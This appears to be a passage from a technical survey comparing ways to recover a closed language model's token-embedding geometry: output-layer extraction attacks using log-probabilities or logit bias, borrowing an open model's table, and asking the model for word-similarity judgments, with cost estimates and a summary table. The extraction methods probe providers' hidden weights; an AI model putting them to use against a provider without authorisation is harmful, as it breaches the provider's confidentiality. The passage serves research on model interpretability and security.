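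In a tied model, the output-layer attack also recovers the input embedding up to a linear map G, which gives more information than the topology alone. The result applies to the token vectors themselves and does not assume that there is a continuous shape between them or that the model is generic. G can compress some directions until they are hard to detect, as in the earlier example of the narrowed strip of paper, but it cannot bend the geometry.

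A researcher could therefore check Algorithm 1 on a closed model with tied tables by recovering the table through the output layer, running the single-token prompts separately, and comparing the two sets of coordinates. The interface would still have to allow the output-layer attack, and the researcher would need some assurance that the tables are tied, which providers may not give. Carlini and colleagues point out that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed nothing about its architecture.

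When a model has separate input and output embedding tables, little can be inferred about the input table from the output table beyond the probable dimension of the latent space. Lee and colleagues compared the Llama 3 models that have separate tables with one another and with those that use a single table for both. The output tables had similar geometry across models, but the input tables did not, so the output geometry can't determine the input geometry. Llemma-7B follows the architecture of Llama 2 7B, which has separate tables, so this attack would not have recovered the embedding that Robinson, Dey and Kushner were looking for.

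In such models, the decomposition also recovers the hidden states in H up to a linear map. If each prompt consists of the same prefix and a single token, every column of H is a set of coordinates for one input token, which is a compressed form of the coordinates in Option 3. Nazir and Finlayson prove that the log-probabilities of D + 1 tokens determine a hidden state up to a linear map, provided that the rows of those tokens are sufficiently independent. In practice, they added about 100 tokens because some rows were nearly dependent. Relating the coordinates to the input table still requires the embedding theorem, so this method is a more efficient version of Algorithm 1 rather than a replacement for it.

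### Borrowing an open model's table

If models arrange their tokens in similar ways, an open model's table could stand in for a closed model's. *AlienLM* (Kim and Kang, 2026) relies on this to hide the text that a user sends to a model provider. Its software swaps each token for another using a secret one-to-one mapping, and the user fine-tunes the model to process the swapped text. The two tokens in each swap should look different, so that people can't read the text, but have similar meanings, so that the model is easier to fine-tune. The software measures similarity of meaning by comparing the tokens' vectors. A closed model's vectors are hidden, so the software takes them from a different model's output table. For Llama 3 8B, for example, it uses the table of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. If the stand-in model splits a token into several pieces, the software averages the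 pieces' vectors.

Kim and Kang compared this substitute with Llama 3 8B's own output table, using the average score on seven benchmarks after fine-tuning.

| Source of the mapping | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B's own output table | 55.07 |
| Qwen 2.5's output table | 53.32 |
| Random mapping | 36.96 |

The stand-in achieved 90 percent of the improvement over a random mapping. That is good evidence that the same tokens are roughly related in both models, but weak evidence about finer geometry. The software only needs to find one suitable partner for each token among its 100 nearest neighbours, and many partners might work equally well. The stand-in could pass this test and still give the wrong dimension. The comparison also involves only output tables.

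Lee and colleagues directly measured how similar the embedding geometry is between models. For each of three model families, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, they sampled 20,000 tokens and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, which depends on the angle between the two tokens' vectors. They correlated these similarities between models. Most models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families agreed closely, apart from the separate input tables, and the correlation between a base model and its instruction-tuned version was always close to 1. The Gemma 2 models had low correlations even with one another.

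The agreement extended to small neighbourhoods. When each token's vector was written as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, most tokens had similar weights in different models of the same family. A linear map from one model's output table to another's, fitted on 100,000 tokens, was good enough to transfer steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour.

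These comparisons are a favourable test for a stand-in because models within a family share a developer and a vocabulary, and Lee and colleagues assume that they also share much of their training data. Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B share a vocabulary but not a developer, and Robinson and colleagues report larger-radius median dimensions of 11 and 6 for them. Using one as a stand-in for the other would give a dimension that is off by nearly a factor of two.

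The tokens with an unusually low fiber dimension also differ between the two models. In Llemma-7B they often contain whitespace or non-printing characters, but in Mistral-7B they do not. The 2024 study had found similar clusters of non-printing characters in both. Robinson and colleagues conclude that prompts containing tokens near irregularities probably won't carry over from one model to the other without significant changes.

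None of this rules out a broad resemblance, since the same tokens can be related in two tables of different dimensions. Correlating the input tables of Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which are both public, by the method of Lee and colleagues would show how similar they are. For now, a stand-in seems reasonable for finding related tokens, especially if the closed model has an open model in the same family, but it is a poor way to learn what is peculiar to the closed model. Gemma would be the natural stand-in for Google's closed Gemini models, but the Gemma 2 results suggest that even closely related models can have quite different tables.

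### Asking the model which words are alike

Psychologists infer how people represent meaning from their judgments and word associations, because they cannot observe it directly. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to eight open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns.

In the forced-choice task, the model received a cue word and 16 candidates and had to pick the two candidates most closely related to the cue. Over 313 trials, each of the other nouns appeared once as a candidate for that cue. In the free-association task, the model listed five words it associated with the cue, and the researchers repeated this 126 times for each cue. Together, the two tasks took more than 17.5 million trials.

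Each cue then had a row of counts showing how often the model gave each response. Schiekiera and colleagues gave less weight to responses that were common for all cues, and measured the similarity of two words by comparing their rows. They compared these similarities with the similarities between the models' hidden states for the same words, over 500,000 pairs. The table gives the average correlation across models, layers and ways of extracting the hidden states. It also includes FastText and BERT, two older sources of word vectors, and a consensus that averages the hidden-state similarities of the other seven models.

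| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Consensus of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The forced-choice map contains information about the hidden states, but it is coarse. On average, it correctly identified only one of a word's five nearest neighbours, compared with 0.005 by chance. The consensus identified between two and three. Free association did worse than forced choice, probably because the model could answer with any word, so different cues had few responses in common.

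The consensus is also a kind of stand-in, and it required no queries to the model under study. On this evidence, averaging several open models is a good first step for someone who wants a rough map of a closed model's vocabulary. In a regression that predicted hidden-state similarities for new words, the consensus, FastText and BERT together explained 56.9 percent of the variance. Adding the model's own forced-choice answers raised this by 2.2 percentage points on average. For Gemma 2 9B, the gain reached 15.9 points when the hidden states were averages over many natural sentences. Gemma 2 is also the family with dissimilar token tables, so behavioural questions may help most where stand-ins are least reliable, although one model is weak evidence for this.

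A more basic limitation for inferring the input embedding's geometry is that Schiekiera and colleagues excluded the embedding table from the comparison. They expected it to reflect the form of words more than their meaning in context. The correlation of 0.43 is therefore with vectors inside the transformer. With most ways of extracting those vectors, the agreement peaked about 30 percent of the way through the layers. How well the answers match the input table is unknown, but all eight models are open, so the existing data could be used to find out.

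The method is also hard to extend to a whole vocabulary. A model can judge whether "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "democracy", but the question makes little sense for a word fragment or a non-printing character. The number of trials also grows with the square of the vocabulary size. Testing one model takes 1.6 million forced-choice trials for 5,000 words and 2.5 billion for 200,000 tokens. At 100 input tokens and six output tokens per trial, the cost at GPT-6 Sol's rates rises from about $400 to $650,000.

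The task would be closer to Algorithm 1 if every cue came with the same lists of candidates. Schiekiera and colleagues shuffled the candidates separately for each cue, so the answers for two cues come from different lists. With shared lists, only the cue would vary within an otherwise fixed prompt, and the probability of each choice would be a smooth function of the cue's vector. The embedding theorem's extension to longer prompts should then apply, given enough of these probabilities. Using a fixed set of a few dozen lists would also avoid quadratic growth in the number of queries. However, the researcher would have to repeat each question many times to estimate the probabilities from text, which would bring back the sampling error that makes Algorithm 1 require so many queries.

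The table below compares these routes with Algorithm 1.

| Route | Access needed | Object recovered | Ambiguity left | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token prompts (Algorithm 1) | probabilities, or many text responses per token | coordinates for the input tokens | any homeomorphism | Llemma-7B |
| Output layer | log-probabilities, logit bias or both, for more than D prompts | output table, and the input table if the two are tied | invertible linear map and a common shift | six open models; OpenAI's ada and babbage; hidden dimension only for three more OpenAI models |
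| Output layer with a fitted ellipsoid | log-probabilities for far more prompts | output table with weighted columns | rotation or reflection, and the unknown weights | one model with a million parameters |
| Stand-in table | the closed model's vocabulary | another model's table | unknown differences between the models | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, by benchmark scores |
| Similarity judgments | text responses | similarities between words | no known limit on the distortion | eight open models, compared with hidden states only |
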